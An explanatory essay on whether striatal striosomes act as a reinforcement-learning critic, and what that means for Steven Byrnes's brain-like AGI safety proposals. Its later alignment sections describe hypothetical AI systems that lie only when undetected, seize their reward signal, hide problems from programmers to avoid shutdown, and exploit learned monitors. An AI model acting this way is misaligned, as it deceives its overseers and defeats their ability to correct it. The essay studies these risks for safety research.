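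Stimulating the cells with light, which can target them more precisely, gave a different result. In *Optogenetic stimulation of striatal patches modifies habit formation and inhibits dopamine release* (2021), mice could walk between two chambers, one of which triggered 5 Hz light pulses to their patches. They showed no clear preference for either chamber. The stimulation also reduced dopamine release, which fits the effect of stimulating D1 striosomal neurons in the dual-pathway study by Lazaridis and colleagues. This makes it harder to attribute the rats' eagerness for stimulation in the 1998 study to those neurons.

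Work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, also from 2020, suggests why such experiments disagree. Researchers there studied a group of striosomal neurons that belong to the direct pathway and express the gene Tshz1. These cells responded mainly to punishment and to cues that predicted it. Activating them was aversive to the mice, and inhibiting them impaired learning from punishment but not from reward.

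This is stronger evidence about learning than the change in engagement, because the manipulation affected one kind of learning but not the other. But it does not support the idea that all striosomal tissue acts as a single critic. Stimulating every striosomal neuron at once would activate cells with opposite effects, and the result could depend on which cells the electrode or mouse line mainly targeted.

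### The matrix as actor

If striosomes are the critic and the matrix is the actor, matrix neurons should mainly represent actions. The tone experiment could not test this well, because the mice got water whether or not they licked and had no choice to make. Its main result about the matrix was that matrix neurons responded much like striosomal neurons.

Bloem, Huda and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplexed action-outcome representation by striatal striosome-matrix compartments*, used a foraging task in which mice had to seek rewards while avoiding punishments. Neurons in both compartments linked actions to their outcomes, and a single neuron could represent both a good and a bad outcome of the same action. Striosomes represented outcomes more strongly than the matrix did, especially surprising ones. The difference is again one of degree, and a strong response to surprising outcomes looks more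 like a prediction error than a value prediction.

Some versions of the proposal are consistent with these results. Makoto Ito and Kenji Doya suggested that matrix neurons learn action values, meaning the reward to expect from each possible action. In that case, the matrix should carry value signals too. But this makes the proposal harder to test, because both compartments would predict reward, with striosomes representing the value of the overall situation. Only a task with several actions could distinguish the two kinds of value.

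The "decision-space" model by Dirk Beck, Alexander Friedman and colleagues departs further from the actor–critic scheme. In it, striosomes determine which considerations, such as reward or cost, matter in the current situation. These considerations form the space in which the animal decides, and the matrix calculates the value of each action within it. For example, a hungry mouse near a cat might weigh both food and danger, while the same mouse in its nest might weigh food alone. Striosomal activity would still vary with reward and influence engagement, so much of the evidence above fits this model as well as it fits a critic.

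Koszeghy and Passecker nevertheless treat striosomes as the critic and the matrix as the actor. Their review extends this division to the whole striatum, with the ventral part selecting goals, the dorsomedial part selecting strategies and the dorsolateral part selecting movements. In each part, matrix neurons keep the animal committed to its current choice, while striosomes evaluate that choice and adjust learning through dopamine. The prefrontal cortex can change the choice quickly through the matrix or more slowly through striosomes.

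They concede that support for the matrix's role is mainly theoretical, and that they know of no experiment that isolates its contribution to selecting actions. They argue instead that most recordings of action-related neurons in the dorsal striatum probably came from the matrix, because it makes up most of that region. This is plausible, but it does not show that striosomal neurons behave differently. They also overstate the anatomical argument. They write that matrix neurons project only to non-dopamine targets, but Smith and colleagues traced projections from both compartments to the pars compacta.

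On the main rival view, the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor is in the dorsal striatum. Koszeghy and Passecker reply that striosomes make up a larger share of the ventral striatum than of the dorsal striatum, so critic-like signals in the ventral striatum might come from striosomes. They add that an animal benefits from separate critics for goals and strategies, since a good strategy can still fail to reach a valuable goal. Testing the claim about striosomes would require recordings that distinguish them from matrix in the ventral striatum. Both conditioning studies above recorded from the dorsal striatum.

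### A prediction-error circuit in the accumbens

The most detailed evidence on how the striatum helps compute prediction errors comes from the ventral striatum. Researchers in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard replaced natural reward with light that activated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens of mice (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, preprint; reported in Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). One odour preceded the light on 75% of trials, and another preceded nothing.

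Over days of training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the first odour and responded less to the expected light. Their activity dipped when the light failed to come. The responses to the odour and to the missing light were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons in the accumbens also came to respond more to the first odour, but D2 neurons did not.

The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly in mice with no training. These neurons inhibit their targets, yet the dopamine neurons first fired a burst, which peaked within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only then fell below their baseline. This is close to what a temporal-difference error requires. In continuous time and without any reward, the error is

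δ(t) = dV/dt + ln(γ) × V(t)

where V(t) is the value at time t and dV/dt is how fast it is changing. Suppose V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for three seconds and drops back to 0. The jump produces a positive burst. While V stays constant, only the second term remains, and with the researchers' estimate of 0.53 per second for γ it equals ln(0.53), or about −0.63. The final drop produces a sharp dip.

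Dopamine neurons followed this pattern when the researchers activated D1 neurons with steady trains of light. Their responses also matched the equation when the light ramped up or down. A model with γ fixed at 1, which responds only to change, fitted the data worse.

In a test with natural rewards, Campbell and colleagues also used the drug muscimol to silence the lateral accumbens in six mice. Dopamine neurons then responded less to an odour that predicted water and more to the predicted water, while their response to unexpected water stayed about the same. This is what the 1995 model predicts for a silenced critic. It fits less easily with PVLV, in which the patch-like neurons should affect only the response to the water. But muscimol silences every type of neuron in the area, so other cells could account for the weaker response to the odour.

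Outside researchers quoted by Mesa raised further doubts. Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham said the claim would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed the animals' choices. Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, said the results do not fully rule out his model, in which dopamine signals whether one event caused another.

Campbell and colleagues did not distinguish D1 neurons in striosomes from those in the matrix, which is the main limitation of their work for the striosome proposal. They found the same burst followed by inhibition when they stimulated D1 neurons in the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum. This result counts against the view that only the ventral striatum can act as a critic, but it does not show which compartment acts as one.

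The sequence of burst and inhibition closely resembles the fast excitation and slow inhibition that Houk, Adams and Barto attributed to striosomes. Striosomes might produce both. Alternatively, matrix neurons might produce the burst by silencing the pars reticulata cells that inhibit dopamine neurons, while striosomes supply the inhibition through their direct projection. In that case the two compartments would compute the error together, and neither would be the critic on its own. The 2024 dual-pathway study can't distinguish these explanations, because eight seconds of steady stimulation should lower dopamine under either one. Repeating the Harvard group's light patterns on the D1 neurons of one compartment at a time would show whether striosomes can produce the initial burst.

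## What the identification would mean for AI alignment

Even if later experiments confirm that striosomes act as a critic, they may not carry Byrnes's valence guess. The signal goes to the same place in both accounts, but the accounts divide the striatum differently and differ on how many signals it computes. Byrnes's argument about AI depends very little on this anatomy.

### Output, layout and number

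Striosomes project directly to the dopamine neurons. Byrnes's predictors also send signals to them, since he lists both parts of the substantia nigra among the predictors' targets. But one of those parts, the pars reticulata, receives much of its striatal input from the matrix, as does the globus pallidus, which he also lists. Either compartment would therefore fit his list.

A textbook critic changes behaviour only through learning, but the valence guess also acts immediately, because in defer-to-predictor mode it determines whether the current thought persists. When a reader asked whether, in that mode, the learned predictors supply all the information that steers the choice of thoughts, Byrnes answered "basically yes". For the identification to hold, striosomes would need the same immediate influence. Experiments in mice give this some support, since changing striosomal activity altered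 how much the animals moved and how far they engaged with a task, but neither result shows that a mouse dropped one plan for another.

The striosome proposal divides the striatum by compartment, while Byrnes divides it by region. His post *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, places the whole striatum in the Learning Subsystem, so in his model the border between striosomes and matrix does not separate learned circuits from innate ones. Speculatively, both divisions could be right if region determines what a group of neurons predicts and compartment determines where the prediction goes.

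The mismatch in number is harder to resolve. A striosome critic computes one quantity, while Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, including the valence guess. The essay in Asterisk describes a similar proposal from 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Byrnes also thinks the valence predictor has orders of magnitude more neurons than the one for salivation, which makes it more accurate. Striosomes are an unlikely place for the largest predictor in the striatum, especially as some of their neurons seem to predict air puffs.

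### The objection to PVLV

Byrnes came closest to discussing direct striatal control of dopamine in his 2021 notes on PVLV, the model in which patch-like neurons cancel the dopamine response to an expected reward. He objected that PVLV made dopamine too simple a function of forebrain signals. He wanted the hypothalamus and brainstem to be "a big black box sitting between" those signals and dopamine release.

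His reason was that the same reaction can be good or bad depending on the animal's state, as in the salt experiment. Salivating in expectation of salt is a good sign if the animal lacks salt and a bad sign if it has just eaten too much. But a fixed connection from the salivation predictor to the dopamine neurons would have the same effect in both states. Byrnes also objected that PVLV uses a single dopamine signal and relies on different receptors to sort reactions into good and bad. This would fix in advance whether cringing or relaxing goes with reward.

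Byrnes's objection to a direct path applies only to predictions whose meaning depends on the state of the body, so it does not rule out a direct path from the valence guess. In the same notes, he accepted a direct connection from the ventral striatum to the lateral habenula, because the brain has to subtract the predicted reward from the actual one. The striosomal routes to the habenula and the dopamine neurons could serve the same purpose.

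Byrnes no longer stands by the anatomy in these posts, though he writes in a warning on *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that the post still has "lots of big kernels of truth". His current map also weakens the objection because it places the substantia nigra in the Steering Subsystem, so a striosomal fibre that ends on a dopamine neuron there has already reached the innate stage. It remains unclear whether signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem can outweigh the striosomal input.

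### A written reward and a learned value

Byrnes studies the brain because engineers might one day use similar principles to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argues that the source code of such a system would have a "reward function slot", which designers would fill with rules that serve the same role as hunger, pain and other innate drives. The system would then learn a value function, the counterpart of the valence guess, and use it to judge plans.

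In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, Byrnes separates two requirements:

- Outer alignment means that the reward function gives high rewards when the system does what its designers intended and low rewards when it does not.
- Inner alignment means that the value function rates each plan according to the reward it would actually bring.

One of Byrnes's examples is a penalty for lying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each lie gains the system 3 points and the penalty is 10. During training the supervisors catch every lie, so the total is always 3 − 10 = −7. A value function that attaches the penalty to lying fits this history just as well as one that attaches it to getting caught.

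Suppose the system considers a lie that nobody can check. The first value function rates the plan at −7, so the system drops it, while the second rates it at +3, so the system goes ahead. The training record would not have revealed this difference. On Byrnes's account, learning may even favour the second value function, because the thought that is active when the teaching signal arrives gets the credit or blame, and at the moment of punishment that thought may well be "they found out".

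Byrnes lists this example under inner alignment, but the fault could equally lie in the reward function. If the designers' code penalises only detected lies, the reward for the undetected lie is +3, so the second value function predicted it correctly and is the inner-aligned one. This overlap helps explain why Byrnes doubts that inner and outer alignment have separate solutions.

An AGI of this kind would also judge plans by its current value function, even if its model of the world predicted a different reward, implying that the value function was wrong. Similarly, Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral, because his Thought Assessors learn far more from direct experience than from reading.

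Making the value function perfectly accurate would create another danger. Seizing control of the reward signal, known as wireheading, would yield enormous reward, so an accurate value function would rate a plan to do so very highly. A value function that rated the plan poorly would be inaccurate, and therefore misaligned by definition. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each update by whether it brings the system closer to their intentions, even if accuracy suffers. He has no reliable method for ensuring that updates do this.

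Engineers can currently deal with such failures by switching the system off, editing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once a system can plan around it. If the system has goals about the state of the world weeks or months ahead, a shutdown would interfere with those goals, so it might hide the problem from the programmers. He does not think a powerful AGI must have only such goals, since people mix them with other preferences and human societies have still developed science and a global economy.

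### Reading and adjusting motives

Separate Thought Assessors might make these failures easier to spot. Each one predicts one fixed thing about the current thought. Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", a crude substitute for understanding the whole network. Designers would have to choose in advance what each assessor predicts, but they would get predictions even for thoughts that nobody could decipher. With a separate predictor for each drive, an engineer could see, for example, that a plan scored well because it satisfied curiosity rather than because it would help anyone.

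Designers could also adjust motives quickly. In a game-playing program that learns without a model of the world, a new reward function changes behaviour only gradually. In Byrnes's design, changing the weight on each predictor would immediately change how the system rates even its long-term plans. Nausea has a similar effect in people, making a plan to eat cake unpleasant.

Byrnes's fourteenth post sketches how an AGI might use these features. Predictors for qualities such as helpfulness would replace those for goosebumps and cortisol. Up to 30,000 more predictors, one for each word in the dictionary, would be used only for monitoring. Byrnes warns against simply adding up the scores that guide action. Suppose a plan scores +20 for reducing global warming and −9 for honesty. The sum is +11, so the system would approve the plan, but a rule that rejects any plan with a negative honesty score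 would block it.

The predictors would still have to learn what helpfulness and honesty are. Designers could train them on labelled videos, but a video of Alice deceiving Bob would not necessarily teach the system to avoid deceiving people itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and has only a vague idea of how to solve it. Learned predictors are also most likely to fail on new ideas, and a highly capable system would have many of those. The Thought Generator compounds this problem because it learns to produce thoughts that score well, so it in effect also searches for plans that the predictors overrate.

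As a safeguard, a simple monitor could detect thoughts unlike anything in training and force their valence to be negative. If the monitor were too strict, the system might do nothing. Byrnes expects that developers would then loosen it until the system became useful, perhaps losing the protection.

He doubts that better tools for reading the whole network would be enough either. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he writes that a brain-like model of the world might contain millions of unlabelled entries. Some might be hard to put into words, like the unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson, and all could change as the system learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check them might lose to a less careful competitor. Byrnes still supports such tools as part of a plan.

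### What depends on the wiring

These arguments about reward and value don't depend on striosomes, and would hold equally well if the brain's critic were in the matrix or spread across both compartments. They require only a written reward function, a value function that learns from it and a planner that relies on the result. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares the safety-relevant parts of brain-like AGI to a type of algorithm, actor–critic learning with a world model and a value function that has many separate outputs. He adds that ersatz interpretability and quick changes of weight would work in any actor–critic system with such outputs.

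An engineer can program an override into an AI whether or not the brain has one, which supports Byrnes's view that the anatomy he deleted in 2024 was "unnecessary for the series anyway". The wiring matters more if the brain is used as evidence that innate circuits can keep control of a capable learner.

How much control they have depends on how strongly they can overrule learned value. Byrnes doubts that the brain switches cleanly between override and defer-to-predictor modes, and suggests that it may take a weighted average. If w is the weight on the innate value R, and G is the valence guess, the valence is

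v = wR + (1 − w)G

Suppose G is +6 for a harmful plan and R is −4. At w = 0.5 the valence is +1 and the plan persists, but at w = 0.8 it is −2 and the plan fades. The salt experiment shows that a bodily need can reverse a learned aversion, but it does not measure this weight or show that it is the same for other drives. Testing how far hypothalamic signals can counteract striosomal inhibition of dopamine neurons would help estimate it. If learned value usually won, the brain would be a poor precedent for controlling an AI through its reward function.

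The critic's inputs also matter, and they could differ depending on whether the critic is in striosomes or matrix. A predictor can link an outcome only to information that reaches it. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with nausea or a sound with a shock, but not a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. Byrnes suggests that the nausea predictor may receive taste signals but no sounds, while the predictor for freezing may receive sounds but no taste signals. If striosomes carry the valence guess, their stronger limbic and prefrontal input might make it easier to attach value to goals than to particular movements. The effect may be small, since both compartments receive both kinds of input. But an AI designer could restrict the value function's inputs, which Byrnes thinks might reduce the drive to wirehead.

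Anatomy would matter more for giving an AGI innate drives modelled on human social instincts, an alternative that Byrnes considers somewhat more promising. Designers would need to know which innate signals produce compassion and which predictors those signals train. Most of the missing detail concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a complete account of striosomes would not supply it.

### Whether future AI will resemble the brain

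The argument applies only if someone builds brain-like AGI, which Byrnes considers possible but not certain. Large language models (LLMs) learn first by imitating human text, and they often follow instructions in a common-sense way. If their successors reach AGI by the same route, a theory of brain-like motivation may be of little help in understanding them.

Byrnes replied in 2026 that LLMs were not AGI. His test was whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Brain-like algorithms could pass it because, by definition, they could do whatever people can. He also argued that the good behaviour of LLMs does not show how brain-like AGI would behave, because the two are "profoundly different algorithm classes". He attributed that good behaviour mainly to imitation, which a system that learned from reward would lack.

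The system could also understand what its designers wanted without coming to want it. Byrnes uses a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and intended people to eat their own children. People would understand the intention and still refuse to adopt it.

The claim that LLMs fall short is the weaker part of the reply, because a gap in current abilities does not show that only a brain-like design can close it. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could come earlier or later than that.

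Byrnes's warning about different algorithms is more persuasive, but the two classes overlap. Developers also train LLMs by reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen reward can misdirect these models too. But some common training methods use no critic, and others discard it when training ends. Models trained in these ways would have no valence guess for an engineer to inspect, so his warning about rewards would apply to them more readily than his proposal for reading their motives.
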